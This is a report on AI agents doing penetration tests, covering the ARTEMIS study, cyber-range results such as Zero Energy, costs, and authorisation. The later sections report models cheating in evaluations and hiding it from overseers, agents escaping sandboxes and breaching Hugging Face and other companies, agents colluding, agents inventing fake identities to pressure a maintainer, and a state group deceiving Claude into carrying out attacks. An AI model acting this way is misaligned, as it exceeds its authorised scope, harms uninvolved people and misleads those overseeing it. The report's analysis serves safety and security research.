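That conclusion is plausible but rests on one attempt per hint. ARTEMIS found one of the flaws with a low-detail hint but missed it with a medium-detail one, which looks like chance. The paper is also inconsistent about the TinyPilot flaw. According to the text, ARTEMIS found it with the high- and medium-detail hints, but the results table lists the medium-detail hint and the one that named only the machine. The trials do clearly show that, with vague hints, ARTEMIS often reported a minor flaw on the machine and moved on without finding the serious one.

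### Limits of the comparison

The professionals had up to ten hours of active work, while most penetration tests last one or two weeks. Longer tests might favour people, because the best professionals tended to use one weakness to get deeper into the network, whereas ARTEMIS usually reported it straight away. But they might also favour agents, because only ARTEMIS was still submitting findings after eight and a half hours (Jones, 2025, *Conducting The First Live Enterprise Comparison Between Agents and Human Professionals*).

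The university's IT staff knew about the test and approved suspicious actions that they would normally have blocked. The results therefore show how well the testers found weaknesses, but are little evidence of whether they could have avoided detection.

The sample was also small, and Lin and colleagues say that ten people and two runs of ARTEMIS were too few for meaningful statistical tests. The agents and the professionals may not have been fully independent either. According to an appendix, the researchers based the design of the second version of the scaffold on their analysis of how Professional 2 worked.

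Nobody knows how many vulnerabilities the network contained, so recall cannot be calculated. The professionals found 49 different ones between them. Most of the professionals found the same two, but most of the other vulnerabilities were each found by only one or two people, which suggests that many more remained.

The models date from 2025, and newer ones are considerably stronger. *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* (Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues, 2026) found that AI as of April 2026 made offensive skills much more widely available than the models of 2025 had. The share of findings that are valid may also have risen. In an update on Project Glasswing, its programme for finding flaws in important software, Anthropic reported that reviewers, mostly from independent security firms, had checked 1,752 findings that its Mythos Preview model rated high or critical and found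 90.6% of them valid.

Only 62.4% were both valid and high or critical in severity, so the model had overrated the severity of nearly a third of the real flaws. These findings came from source code, and a test on a live network might produce different rates. Still, the figures suggest that a model can become quite reliable at judging whether a flaw exists while remaining much less reliable at judging how serious it is.

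### What an AI test costs

Lin and colleagues compare ARTEMIS at $18 an hour with a professional at $60 an hour. The $18 version used only GPT-5 and came seventh. The version that came second cost $59 an hour, almost the same as the average salary of an American penetration tester.

The comparison changes when cost is measured per valid finding. At these hourly rates, over the ten hours that counted, the GPT-5 version cost about $30 per valid finding and the multi-model version cost $66. The professionals averaged 6.9 valid findings each, which comes to about $87 per finding if they worked ten hours at $60 an hour, or $290 based on the $2,000 each of them actually received.

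The cost figures for ARTEMIS cover only model fees. A member of the research team watched each agent at all times and could stop it, while a member of the IT department monitored the network. Paying one observer even $20 an hour would more than double the cost of the cheaper version. Someone also has to check the reports, and nearly half of the cheaper version's reports were false or duplicates.

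Fortune (2026) reported a far larger saving from a study by two security companies, Wiz and Irregular. Their agents solved nine of ten challenges based on real attacks. The model fees were under $50, for work that would typically cost close to $100,000 with human researchers. Each challenge had a clear target and a flag, so nobody had to choose where to look or check whether the agent had succeeded.

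In Irregular's *Testing AI Agents on Web Security Challenges*, the agents no longer solved all nine challenges when the researchers made them search the whole domain. Each success cost 2 to 2.5 times as much, though still only $1 to $10. The agents jumped from site to site and seldom followed a promising lead for long.

The challenge that all the models failed involved secrets a company had left in public code repositories. According to SC Media, the agents ignored the repositories and attacked the company's system directly. A human tester recognised the dead ends and tried something else.

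### British government tests and the burden of checking

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that evaluates AI models, used several models to look for configuration errors in its own cloud platform. AISI's *Finding Cloud Misconfigurations with Frontier AI* describes the two-week exercise. Staff worked on a separate copy of the platform with the same defences but no real data. They assumed the attacker already had an ordinary researcher's access and wanted to reach other people's data.

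They tried three methods. In the first, a coding agent read the platform's source code and reported possible flaws. In the second, an agent worked on its own inside the running platform and tried to reach information that a researcher should not see. In the third, a security specialist directed the model, approved each action and followed up the best leads by hand.

Code review was the easiest method to set up and produced the most reports of high and critical flaws, but it also took the most human time. Experienced engineers found that many of the flaws in the model's reports were less serious than stated or impossible to exploit in practice. Some were deliberate compromises by the engineers. For others, a safeguard elsewhere in the code already solved the problem.

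Both methods that attacked the running platform found a serious flaw in how it separated users from one another. An ordinary user could combine five steps to get into other people's work and data without those people doing anything. AISI's engineers could understand the route once they saw it, but thought a routine review would probably have missed it. Excluding staff time, one model found it for under £150 in fees, and the whole project cost less than £1,000.

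An attack on a running system produces better evidence than reading the code because the agent either reaches the protected data or does not. Engineers still need to check the agent's claim, but they no longer have to work out from the code whether an attack would succeed.

The exercise also gives some indication of how easily monitoring can detect such agents, which the Stanford study could not do. A basic commercial alert system flagged none of the autonomous agent's activity as a security event. A more advanced monitoring system detected repeated attempts to take on other credentials and some unexpected network traffic.

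The Government Cyber Coordination Centre's *When AI Leaves the Lab*, a case study from June 2026, describes a larger project that had similar problems with checking. Over a month, teams from nine British government organisations used AI to examine public source code. They produced 407 findings for £13,000 in model fees, or about £32 each. Some were critical, and the organisations have since fixed all of those. Others were flaws the organisations already knew about and had contained.

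The agents produced possible findings far faster than people could check them, so some teams built filters. One team passed each code repository through six stages, in which each agent checked and challenged the previous one's work. One agent lowered the rating of a finding after discovering a backup mechanism. A person still checked every line before the team passed a finding on. Another team ran ordinary scanners first and gave the results to the model as leads.

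### Replacing testers or changing their work

Jones makes the strongest claim for replacing human testers, writing that purpose-built agents "can outperform most human cybersecurity professionals" at a fraction of the cost. Jones works for Gray Swan, which co-ran the ARTEMIS study and sells automated testing. The study partly supports the claim. ARTEMIS outscored nine of the ten professionals, but the version that did so cost about as much per hour as a professional earns. Jones also writes that ARTEMIS worked without human oversight, although a researcher watched it throughout.

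On the other side, CREST's *AI in Penetration Testing* concludes that AI is changing testers' work without replacing them, and NCC Group argues that AI cannot replace the human tester. Both have a stake in the question too, since CREST accredits testing companies and NCC Group is one.

Surveys show that testers use AI mostly for tasks before and after the attack itself. CREST found that 47% of organisations used it for reporting and 44% for scanning, but only 9% for autonomous testing by agents. In a separate survey reported by ITPro, 74% of respondents used AI to detect vulnerabilities, 37% to exploit them or link them together, and 35% to check fixes. CREST also surveyed 26 companies that imitate specific attackers, mainly for banks and other financial firms. *AI raises new questions about what penetration testing proves* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that 81% of these companies used AI beyond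 the experimental stage, but that none of the 11 regulated companies that answered the question let it test autonomously.

These numbers measure what companies have chosen to do, which may lag behind what agents can do because caution, regulation and clients' expectations slow adoption. The stronger argument that AI is changing testers' work is that they have to check its findings. ITPro also describes testers who had to deal with invented CVEs, and one who bought an AI tool to save time and ended up doing more manual work. SANS, a security training organisation, describes a surge of AI-written bug bounty reports that look polished but contain little evidence. *AI pentesting in 2026* (2026), a survey of 158 practitioners by the vendor Pentest-Tools.com, found that only 20.3% had a procedure for sorting large numbers of AI findings.

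The need for human review can slow even a well-funded programme. According to VulnCheck, only 9.8% of the findings from Project Glasswing had reached the maintainers of the affected software after five months. Anthropic itself says human review determines the pace.

Agents will probably take over more of the work of finding flaws and proving that they exist. ARTEMIS already tries to reproduce its findings, one of the government teams used agents to challenge one another, and reviewers confirmed nine out of ten of the serious findings they checked from Mythos Preview. Judging business risk is harder to automate because the necessary facts are often in people's heads. AISI needed its most experienced engineers to review the code findings, partly because they knew which apparent flaws were deliberate choices. An organisation without such people could buy hundreds of findings cheaply and still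 not know which flaws to fix first.

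## Autonomy: how much of an intrusion an agent completes alone

ARTEMIS usually reported a weakness and moved on, while a real intruder would have used it to get further into the network. The number of flaws an agent finds therefore doesn't show how much of an intrusion it can complete alone. That depends on what the agent receives at the start and what it has to finish.

An agent may start with a foothold, meaning some access inside the target network. If an agent starts on Larkfield's web server, somebody else has already found and exploited the upload form. If it also has the backup account's password, it only needs to try that password on the file server. A foothold can also come from an earlier intruder. Sperisen and colleagues saw one model build on another model's progress on the same system, which saved time and money.

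Hints can make a large difference. *How Reliable Are AI Attackers Against a Fixed Vulnerable Target?* (2026) cites an early experiment in which GPT-4 exploited 87% of a set of published flaws when given their CVE descriptions, but 7% without them. Limits on the agent's tokens, hours or attempts also matter.

Test goals vary just as much, from running a single command on a single server to taking over a whole network. Taking over a network without anyone noticing is harder still.

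### Why success at single steps does not add up

Suppose an intrusion has *n* steps, each step succeeds with probability *p*, and any failure ends the attempt. If the steps are independent, the chance of completing the intrusion is:

P(complete) = *p*ⁿ

One of AISI's simulated attacks has 32 steps. An agent that succeeds at 95% of steps would complete it about 19% of the time, because 0.95³² ≈ 0.19. To complete it 60% of the time, the agent would need to succeed at about 98.4% of steps. A test of single steps might hardly distinguish these two rates, but the higher one roughly triples the chance of a complete intrusion.

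Real agents can often retry a failed step, so this model fits them poorly. With *k* attempts at a step, the chance of getting past it becomes 1 − (1 − *p*)ᵏ. An agent that succeeds on 80% of single attempts would complete a 32-step intrusion less than 0.1% of the time (0.8³²) with one try per step. With three tries per step, it would get past each step 99.2% of the time and complete the intrusion 77% of the time.

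That calculation is optimistic because it assumes that the agent notices each failure and that each new attempt has the same chance of success as the last. ARTEMIS once mistook a failed login for a successful one, so it had no reason to try again. An agent that lacks the right idea may fail in the same way every time, and repeated wrong passwords may lock the account it needs.

*Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (2026) gives an example of how one weak step can lower the success rate of a whole attack. Agents had to exploit a web application and then get a copy of a language model running. Claude Opus 4.5 refused the task in 6 of 43 runs. In the other 37, it always found the application and the model files, but only 26 runs reached the last step, and the copied model responded in only six. The overall success rate was 14%, despite perfect scores on several steps.

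GPT-5.4 had trouble earlier in the chain. It found the model files in 34 runs but reached the last step in only 12, all of which succeeded. It refused in 46 of its 82 runs, so its success rate is 15% if refusals count as failures and 33% if they are excluded.

### The Last Ones and Cooling Tower

AISI tests complete intrusions on cyber ranges, which are simulated networks for practising or measuring attacks. The 32-step attack takes place on The Last Ones, a range that imitates a company network. According to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, the attack runs from reconnaissance to control of the whole network and would take a person about 20 hours. The agent starts with network access, and the designers left a weak route for it to find. Nobody defends the range, and the agent isn't penalised for actions that would normally trigger an alert.

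In April 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete The Last Ones. It succeeded in 3 of 10 runs, each limited to 100 million tokens, and completed 22 steps on average. Claude Opus 4.6 came next with an average of 16 steps.

These figures allow a rough check of the independence assumption. If every step had the same chance of success and 30% of runs reached the end, the failed runs would stop after about 12 steps on average. Mythos Preview's seven failed runs averaged about 18 steps. This suggests the failures clustered at a few difficult points later in the attack, although ten runs are too few to be sure.

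AISI then tested a newer version of Mythos Preview. *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that this version completed The Last Ones in 6 of 10 runs, while OpenAI's GPT-5.5 did so in 3 of 10. The rise from the earlier Mythos Preview's three completions to six could be chance, since a rise at least this large would occur nearly one time in five if the two versions were equally good.

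The newer version of Mythos Preview completed a second range, Cooling Tower, in 3 of 10 runs, which is further evidence that the model had improved. No model had completed this range before. Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* describes it as a seven-step attack on an industrial control system, the kind of system that runs physical equipment. The earlier version had got stuck in the range's ordinary office technology, so its failure was little evidence about its ability to attack industrial equipment. Cooling Tower has far fewer steps than The Last Ones but took longer for a model to solve, so the number of steps is a poor guide to difficulty.

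### Time horizons

Two ranges were too few to measure a trend, so AISI tracks progress with a larger set of self-contained tasks. It estimates each model's time horizon, which is the length of task the model can complete with a given reliability. A task's length is the time a human expert would need for it. With a limit of 2.5 million tokens per task, AISI estimates that Claude Sonnet 4.5 would succeed 80% of the time on tasks that take an expert 16 minutes.

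AISI timed experts on more than a third of the tasks and used expert estimates for the rest. It fitted an exponential curve to the results of the best models at each date. In November 2025, AISI estimated that time horizons were doubling every eight months, or growing nearly threefold a year. By February 2026, its estimate was 4.7 months, or almost sixfold a year. Leaving out any single model gave an estimate between 4.1 and 5.0 months.

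Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then did much better than either trend predicted, but AISI could not tell by how much because its tasks were too easy for them. Only six tasks take an expert eight hours or more, and the longest takes 12. Mythos Preview solved all six every time. GPT-5.5 solved five every time, and the sixth every time once AISI removed the token limit.

Success on long tasks did not guarantee success on a whole intrusion. The first version of Mythos Preview that AISI tested on The Last Ones failed seven times out of ten, even with 40 times the token limit for the shorter tasks. On a range, an agent has to decide for itself which tasks to attempt and carry what it learns from one machine to the next.

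### Zero Energy

In December 2026 AISI published results from its hardest range, Zero Energy, which simulates a company that does sensitive commercial research. AISI wanted to see whether models could find and exploit a route into a well-designed network when nobody had planted one (*Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra*, 2026). The security firm SpecterOps helped build the range, and NCSC helped review its security architecture.

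Zorz (2026) describes the set-up in *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range*. Zero Energy has three separately administered groups of Windows accounts and machines, for corporate, management and research use. Its defences include a dedicated workstation for administrators, signed or encrypted internal traffic, and software on the machines that looks for malicious activity. The models started on an attacker's machine that could reach the network, but they had no credentials for it. AISI told them only their goal, which was to take control of the research systems by recovering the scrambled password of the main administrator account.

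OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs. Its predecessor, GPT-6 Astra, succeeded in all 11 runs it completed, and a fault in the test infrastructure cut short a twelfth. GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI released in July, failed every time. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) adds that, according to AISI, Sol might have succeeded with more time, more tokens or different prompts.

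Twelve successes in a row do not prove that GPT-6.2 Astra would always succeed. A model with a true success rate of 78% would succeed in all 12 runs about one time in 20. Even so, the change since April is large. In April, the best model completed a weakly defended range less than a third of the time, and that range had a planted route.

The models also formed hypotheses about how the defended services worked, designed experiments to test them, and built or repaired their own tools. AISI had not seen this way of working on its earlier ranges. Incalmo, by contrast, needs a ready-made exploit for each weakness.

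GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours, used 73.1 million tokens and cost $168, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra. *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) leads with the fastest run, which took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. Some news coverage compared those five hours with the five months that AISI spent building the range. As Thesis9 points out, the time spent building a test doesn't show how long human attackers would need to solve it.

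### The conditions of the Zero Energy test

The models had an unintended advantage. Zorz quotes AISI's explanation that a mistake in the router's settings let them send traffic that appeared to come from inside the network, so they could reach protected internal services without first breaking into the outward-facing machines. They were roughly in the position of someone who has plugged a laptop into Larkfield's office network but has no password. The result is strong evidence of what the models can do from that position, but weaker evidence of whether they could have got in from outside.

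AISI had also turned off the models' cyber safeguards, the training and filters that normally make them refuse or limit help with hacking. The test therefore measured what the models could do without those safeguards. OpenAI told the Guardian that it launched GPT-6.2 Astra with tighter safeguards for riskier security work and extra vetting for people who want broader access. An attacker using the public version would first have to get around those restrictions.

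Zero Energy had automated protection but no security team to investigate alerts or remove an intruder. A Windows feature that isolates login secrets was turned off because it worked poorly on the simulated machines, and this may have made credentials easier to steal. The systems' security updates dated from before September 2026.

The models also had no internet access or human help, which made the test harder. AISI calls the results "a floor, not a ceiling" because it believes that better scaffolds, larger budgets or a person steering the agent could improve them.

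AISI considers the results consistent with OpenAI's decision to place both Astra models at "Critical", the top level of OpenAI's scale for cyber capability. A model meets OpenAI's definition of that level if it can find and exploit previously unknown flaws of all severity levels in many well-defended critical systems without human intervention, or if it can devise and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets from start to finish, given only a high-level goal. Zero Energy is evidence of the second ability, but the models had a head start, so they did not show every stage of an attack from outside.

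Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reached a more limited conclusion, that the model could consistently exploit serious flaws in a range of targets but did not succeed against fully hardened ones. The two assessments do not necessarily conflict, because they used different targets and "hardened" has no fixed meaning. Zero Energy followed many standard defensive practices but lacked a security team.

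Irregular's scores also show that a model can do well on individual steps and still fail at a whole intrusion. GPT-5.6 Sol averaged 94% on Irregular's individual network-attack challenges, close to GPT-6 Astra's 100%, but never succeeded on Zero Energy. GPT-6 Astra succeeded there in every run it completed.

On the day AISI published its results, NCSC responded with a post by Peter Haigh, *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026). Haigh argues that progress in the most capable AI models changes the risks for all organisations, and Constantin reports that NCSC wants organisations to reassess their resilience now. This advice is still sound for small companies, even though Zero Energy had no defenders. Larkfield has forty employees and probably nobody watching for alerts at night, and its network has weaknesses that Zero Energy's designers tried to avoid.

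### Studies with much weaker results

A day after AISI's announcement, a review of 111 studies gave a very different impression. *AI agents in penetration tests keep stumbling at the same spot* (Markovic, 2026) reports that five researchers at California State University, San Bernardino, examined experiments from 2025 and 2026. They found that agents can handle separate stages of a test but often lose track of machines, credentials, login sessions and routes when they move from one stage to the next.

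The reviewers attribute most failures of lateral movement to the agent's outdated picture of the network. An agent might, for example, record Larkfield's backup password under the wrong account or keep using a connection that has since closed. The reviewers also found that agents accept plausible output as proof of success, recover badly from failed actions, and pass errors on to other agents.

As evidence that these problems add up, the review cites a 31% success rate for complete attacks in *PentestEval*, for which Yang, Cheng and colleagues (2025) built 12 vulnerable web applications based on real incidents. Each attack starts from a web address and a profile of the target, and typically requires two to four linked actions. An automated version of PentestGPT achieved the 31% rate. PentestGPT succeeded 39% of the time when security experts carried out its instructions by hand, while two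 fully autonomous systems, VulnBot and PentestAgent, succeeded 6% and 3% of the time.

Yang and colleagues also scored nine models on separate stages, giving each one the correct answer to the previous stage. The models chose poorly among possible attacks. Their agreement with the experts' priorities averaged 0.25 out of 1, about the same as ranking the flaws by their standard severity scores. Only 26% of the exploits the models wrote achieved their purpose, but the models repaired 60% of faulty exploits once they saw the error messages.

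These stage scores are poor predictors of complete attacks. Multiplying GPT-4o's scores for finding weaknesses, filtering them, choosing one and writing an exploit gives less than 2%, yet PentestGPT achieved 31% with the same model. Most of the scores measure agreement with experts, and an agent can disagree with an expert and still break in. It can also repair its exploit or try another weakness.

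A larger test from June 2026 falls between PentestEval and Zero Energy. Tech Times' *AI Hacking Agents Reach 69.3% in New Test* (2026) reports that researchers ran 19 models against 300 servers. Each server had one vulnerable service and either one or three secure ones, and the agents had general security tools but no information about the target. The weakest model succeeded 10.7% of the time and the strongest 69.3%. The agents had to find and exploit the vulnerable service but did not have to move through a company's network.

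### Why the results differ

| Test | Models | Starting point | Goal | Success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PentestEval | GPT-4o | Web address and target profile | Break into one web application | 3% to 39%, depending on the system |
| 300 servers | 19 models | General tools, no target information | Break into one server | 10.7% to 69.3%, depending on the model |
| The Last Ones | Claude Mythos Preview, newer version | Access to the network | Take over a weakly defended company network | 6 of 10 runs |
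| Zero Energy | GPT-6.2 Astra | Access to internal systems, no credentials | Take over a hardened research network | 12 of 12 runs |

The simplest targets have some of the lowest success rates, so the difficulty of the targets cannot explain this pattern. The age of the models explains much more. Yang and colleagues' paper completed peer review in October 2026, but all its tests of complete attacks with language models used GPT-4o, which OpenAI released in May 2024. A review of studies from 2025 and 2026 can therefore contain many results from models that were already old.

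The 300-server test shows the model's effect more clearly because every model used the same scaffold, and the best still did more than six times as well as the worst. Zero Energy shows a similar effect between GPT-5.6 Sol and its successors over a few months.

Results also depend on the scaffold. In PentestEval, the three automated systems scored between 3% and 31% using the same model. Tech Times also cites CAIBench, a benchmark in which the combination of model and scaffold changed results by a factor of up to 2.6.

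Budgets are harder to compare. The median successful run by GPT-6.2 Astra used about 29 times as many tokens as AISI allows for its shorter tasks. On The Last Ones, AISI found that Mythos Preview was still making progress as it approached the limit of 100 million tokens. Yang and colleagues let each system stop by its own rules, so a system that stopped before succeeding counted as a failure even if more attempts might have helped.

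Nobody has varied the model, scaffold, target and budget one at a time across all these tests, so we can't tell exactly how much each contributes. *Big Enough to Break Out* (Lovelace, Berryman and colleagues, 2026) has the same problem in its comparison of two generations of PentestGPT on three practice machines. The older version used the open model Kimi K2.5, with a person entering its commands, and solved one machine. The newer version used Claude Opus 4.8, ran without a person and solved all three. Published solutions exist for all three machines, so the models may have seen them in training.

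The same study casts some doubt on the review's explanation for failures. Lovelace and colleagues gave both versions an extra record of what they had already explored, but neither did better. In the failed runs they could examine, the older system still had the evidence it needed but never turned it into a plan of attack. On the two machines it failed to solve, it had completed about half of the smaller tasks. This agrees with Deng and colleagues' finding that agents often fail to connect one stage to the next, although three machines are a narrow basis for a general conclusion.

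The review's description of agents losing their way is therefore plausible for many of the systems researchers have studied, but it does not describe the strongest models of late 2026. GPT-6 Astra reached the goal every time on Zero Energy, working for a median of more than 42 hours. It may have lost track of parts of the network during that time and rediscovered them later.

Accurate records matter to a penetration tester even when the agent succeeds. Markovic reports that the reviewers want a record of where each credential came from, who owns it and where the agent may use it. They also want agents to restore every file, service and permission they change, and they warn against letting the same model carry out an action and decide whether it worked. The newer PentestGPT follows part of this advice by using conventional software to check its evidence. The software accepts an observation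 only if it is an exact excerpt from real output.

### Testing agents against a defended network

None of the four tests includes people who respond to an attack, and this is their main omission. An agent isn't penalized for noisy activity on The Last Ones, but on a company's network, such activity may lead someone to disconnect the machine the agent is using. Irregular's results suggest that this could matter a great deal. GPT-6 Astra succeeded at every network-attack challenge but at only 52% of the evasion challenges, almost the same as GPT-5.6 Sol's 51%.

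The Zero Energy range also lacks the cloud services, real users and accumulated old systems of a real network. An attacker on a company's network would have more to search through but also more ways in, including employees who might open a malicious message, so it is unclear whether a real network of similar quality would be harder or easier to break into.

Earlier exercises were only partly realistic. The Stanford study used a live network, but nobody was trying to stop the testers. AISI's cloud exercise had normal defences but no real users.

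An exercise by human attackers shows how a fuller test might work. IntelFusions' *One SOC caught CISA's red team in 2 minutes. One never did* (2026) describes how the red team of CISA, the US government's cybersecurity agency, used the same methods to attack two organisations at the same time. At a water utility, staff caught the first malicious program and took the affected machines off the network after 10, 2 and 20 minutes. *Water sector passes, government sector fails* (Starks, 2026) reports that this stopped those attempts from going further. At a government organisation, nobody responded, and the red team read the security staff's email to check whether anyone had noticed.

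According to IntelFusions, the red team still gained control of the Windows network at both organisations. A test that recorded only the final outcome would not have shown the difference between them.

The most informative test of an AI agent would use the same approach. With the organisation's permission, the agent would start outside a live network with no credentials, and the defenders would not know when to expect it. A human red team would attack a comparable network with the same goal and time limit. Observers would record how far each attacker got, when staff first noticed it and when they cut off its access. They would also need a way to stop the agent if it left the agreed scope. Running the agent with and without its public safeguards would distinguish what the model can do from what an ordinary customer could make it do.

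One such exercise would not be conclusive, because defenders vary and those who have caught one attack will be looking for the next. Researchers would need to test several organisations and do repeated runs on a range with human defenders, resetting it each time. AISI has said it plans to add active monitoring and real-time incident response to its ranges. It will also test Zero Energy with agents starting both outside and inside the network, to measure separately how well they break in and how well they move around afterwards.

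## Authorisation: what separates a test from an attack

The same actions can be a penetration test or a crime. Larkfield's testers used an upload form to run commands on the company's web server, then logged in to its file server with a password they had found, as a thief could have done. Their work was legitimate because Larkfield had permitted it, they stayed within the agreed scope, and they took care not to cause damage, for instance by stopping after they had opened one database record.

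A break-in can meet some of these conditions and not others. If the testers had gone on to attack the payroll system, their contract would not have covered it, however careful they were. An uninvited outsider who finds a flaw, copies nothing and reports it the same day has acted carefully but without permission.

### How owners give permission

A hired tester's contract gives permission and names the systems, the hours and the forbidden actions. An organisation that also wants reports from strangers can publish a vulnerability disclosure policy, which sets rules for anyone looking for flaws. Such policies often include a "safe harbour", a promise not to take legal action against people who follow the rules. Lin and colleagues relied on Stanford's disclosure policy for the ARTEMIS study. It protected the testers and prohibited excessively disruptive or destructive actions, and the researchers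 limited the scope to 12 sections of the network.

A bug bounty adds payment and usually more rules. One version of Anthropic's bounty policy requires researchers to create accounts with an email address from HackerOne, the platform that hosts the programme. This helps Anthropic confirm reports and tell a researcher's account from an intruder's.

Permission counts only if it comes from someone entitled to give it, which is why Larkfield's scope left out the payroll system.

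### When the tester reads its scope from text

Human testers bring unwritten knowledge to a contract, so it doesn't need a clause telling them not to invent fake people and pressure strangers. An agent receives its scope as a few lines of text in its context, along with the goal and thousands of lines of tool output. It may treat anything the scope leaves out as allowed, or give the scope less weight after hours of work.

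An agent also has no reliable way to check whether a statement of permission is true, because a false statement can use exactly the same words as a true one. In a case Anthropic disclosed in November 2025, a Chinese state-sponsored group persuaded Claude that it was a security firm doing defensive testing. According to the law firm Paul, Weiss, the group tried to break into about 30 organisations, and Claude carried out 80 to 90% of the operation independently.

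Refusing every such request would block legitimate tests too. Lin and colleagues think ARTEMIS's scaffold and prompts are why it avoided the refusals that stopped Claude Code and MAPTA in the approved Stanford test. Whether a model refuses to attack a network can therefore depend more on how the task is presented than on whether the owner has consented.

The people who run an agent have to get permission for the test and make sure the agent stays within it. If it doesn't, the legal position may be unclear. Nolan (2026), reporting for Fortune on that summer's agent incidents, quotes the question "who is ultimately responsible?"

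### Authorised agents that broke the rules

AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, published in July 2026, measures how often models break the rules of AISI's cybersecurity evaluations. It defines cheating as taking a shortcut to the goal that is outside the task's scope or forbidden by its rules. In each task, the model had to find a hidden flag by hacking a simulated system, and nobody prompted it to cheat.

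The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* reports how often five models tried to cheat, over 475 runs each: 14.1% for GPT-5.4, 12.6% for GPT-5.6 Sol, 11.4% for GPT-5.5, 9.1% for Claude Opus 4.7 and 7.8% for Claude Mythos Preview. A language model counted the attempts by reading the full record of each run. The institute tested this monitor on examples that people had identified, and treats the rates as minimums because the monitor may have missed some cases.

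These rates cover actions that differ greatly in seriousness. Some models searched the internet for a published solution, which is cheating in an evaluation but normal practice in a penetration test. Others attacked systems that were not the target, including the one they were running on, which would breach almost any testing contract. The rates are therefore a poor estimate of how often an agent would leave the scope of a commercial test.

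Even a low violation rate matters over many runs. If each run independently had a 7.8% chance of a violation, the chance of at least one violation in ten runs would be 1 − 0.922¹⁰, or about 56%.

In the most extreme case, a task was impossible to solve because AISI had misconfigured it. The model kept trying and eventually ran code on an outside service in an attempt to reach AISI's evaluation systems. This set off a security alert. AISI says the attempt might have worked against less secure systems.

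Asking the models afterwards did not reliably reveal violations. They did not consistently admit what they had done, and they described it as wrong less than half the time. Their written reasoning was not much more reliable. According to The Decoder, Claude Opus 4.7 produced no reasoning for 87% of its cheating actions, and GPT-5.6 Sol's reasoning contained no sign of the violation in 40% of cases. Some models considered whether an action would be cheating, then did it anyway. Supervisors therefore have to check an agent's actions as well as its explanations.

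AISI found no clear link between cheating and capability, and thinks training strongly influences whether a model cheats. Developers may be able to reduce cheating, but it persists more than a year after researchers first reported it. It also occurs outside tests. The Next Web's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* describes an OpenAI model that left its isolated environment during internal use and posted results to a public site that OpenAI had ruled off limits.

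### When real people became targets

Later that month, agents in another AISI evaluation went beyond the test and targeted real people or organisations on the internet. AISI's *Incident Report* covers 122 runs by seven models on two cyber ranges, and agents did this in ten of them. AISI counted 19 such actions. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them, across nine of its 43 runs, and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in a single run.

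In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project and created fake identities to pressure the maintainer into accepting it. The maintainer refused, and AISI found no evidence of resulting harm.

AISI had given the agents internet access so that they could download tools, so they did not have to escape to get online. It had also switched off the developers' filters against hacking. It had not specifically told the agents to leave real people alone, because it was not clear that models trained to behave well needed such an instruction. In some runs, a faulty prompt also led the agent to believe that the task could not be solved within the scope.

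Unclear instructions only partly explain this behaviour, since some agents acted this way even when they had everything they needed to solve the task as intended. In AISI's October follow-up, *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026), researchers replayed the scenario and told the model that the target was a real, unrelated person. The model attacked just as often, although when asked separately it often described such an attack as harmful. A clearer scope may prevent misunderstandings, but it cannot be the only safeguard.

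OpenAI did have a technical barrier, but it failed. According to bne IntelliNews' *Anthropic says Claude AI models breached three companies during cyber tests* (2026), in July an OpenAI agent used an unknown vulnerability to escape an isolated test environment and reach the live systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The evaluator METR later found that about 1,200 agents had been communicating when they were supposed to be isolated, and that about 700 joined the attack.

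Accounts of the models' motive differ. The Decoder reported that they were trying to get the solution to a benchmark, while METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) concluded that they mainly seemed to be trying to learn how the evaluation was scored. The motive made little practical difference to Hugging Face, which had not agreed to any test and, according to UC Today's *OpenAI, Now Anthropic*, had to close the vulnerabilities and rebuild the affected systems.

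Anthropic then reviewed its own tests and found that Claude models had broken into three companies after a configuration error gave the models internet access. ITPro's *Anthropic joins OpenAI in admitting loss of control in cybersecurity tests* adds that nobody had noticed until this review. Enterprise DNA attributes the error to a misunderstanding between Anthropic and its testing partner, Irregular, about whether the agents would have internet access. If so, the two organisations running the test had different understandings of its boundaries.

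### Cathedral and Anthropic

In October 2026 the security start-up Cathedral announced that its AI agents had found a way into Anthropic's internal business systems in under 12 hours. *AI Agents Reached Anthropic Systems in Under 12 Hours* (Chowdhary, 2026) reports that Cathedral ran the test under Anthropic's programme for outside researchers. Cathedral therefore had some form of permission, but the companies disagree about whether it kept to the terms.

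They agree on the basic facts. The agents got in through other companies' software that Anthropic used for work such as sales and personnel management. Anthropic confirmed access to a "limited set" of systems and closed it off the same day. 凤凰网's *前DOGE成员创办的AI初创公司称不到12小时攻破Anthropic内部系统* (2026), which summarises reporting by the *Washington Post*, adds that these systems held some business contacts and basic account records. Anthropic says Cathedral did not reach the company's AI code, its model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) or customers' conversations with Claude. Cathedral's draft report lists salary details, meeting transcripts and internal messages about advanced models.

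Anthropic accuses Cathedral of not fully following the bounty rules, failing to disclose all its activity and exaggerating the danger to national security. Cathedral replies that it kept its access to data to the minimum, in line with good research practice. Tangermann (2026), in *Elon Musk-Linked Startup Says Its AI Agents Hacked Anthropic in Just Hours*, reports that Anthropic says Cathedral first spent days trying to break into Anthropic's own software, so the 12 hours may cover only the route that worked.

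Using other companies' software complicates permission. If Anthropic ran the programs on its own servers, it could probably authorise an attack on them. If the vendors ran them, Anthropic's permission might not have been enough, just as Larkfield's would not cover its payroll system. Chowdhary notes that nobody has named the vendors or the vulnerabilities, so outsiders cannot tell which arrangement applied.

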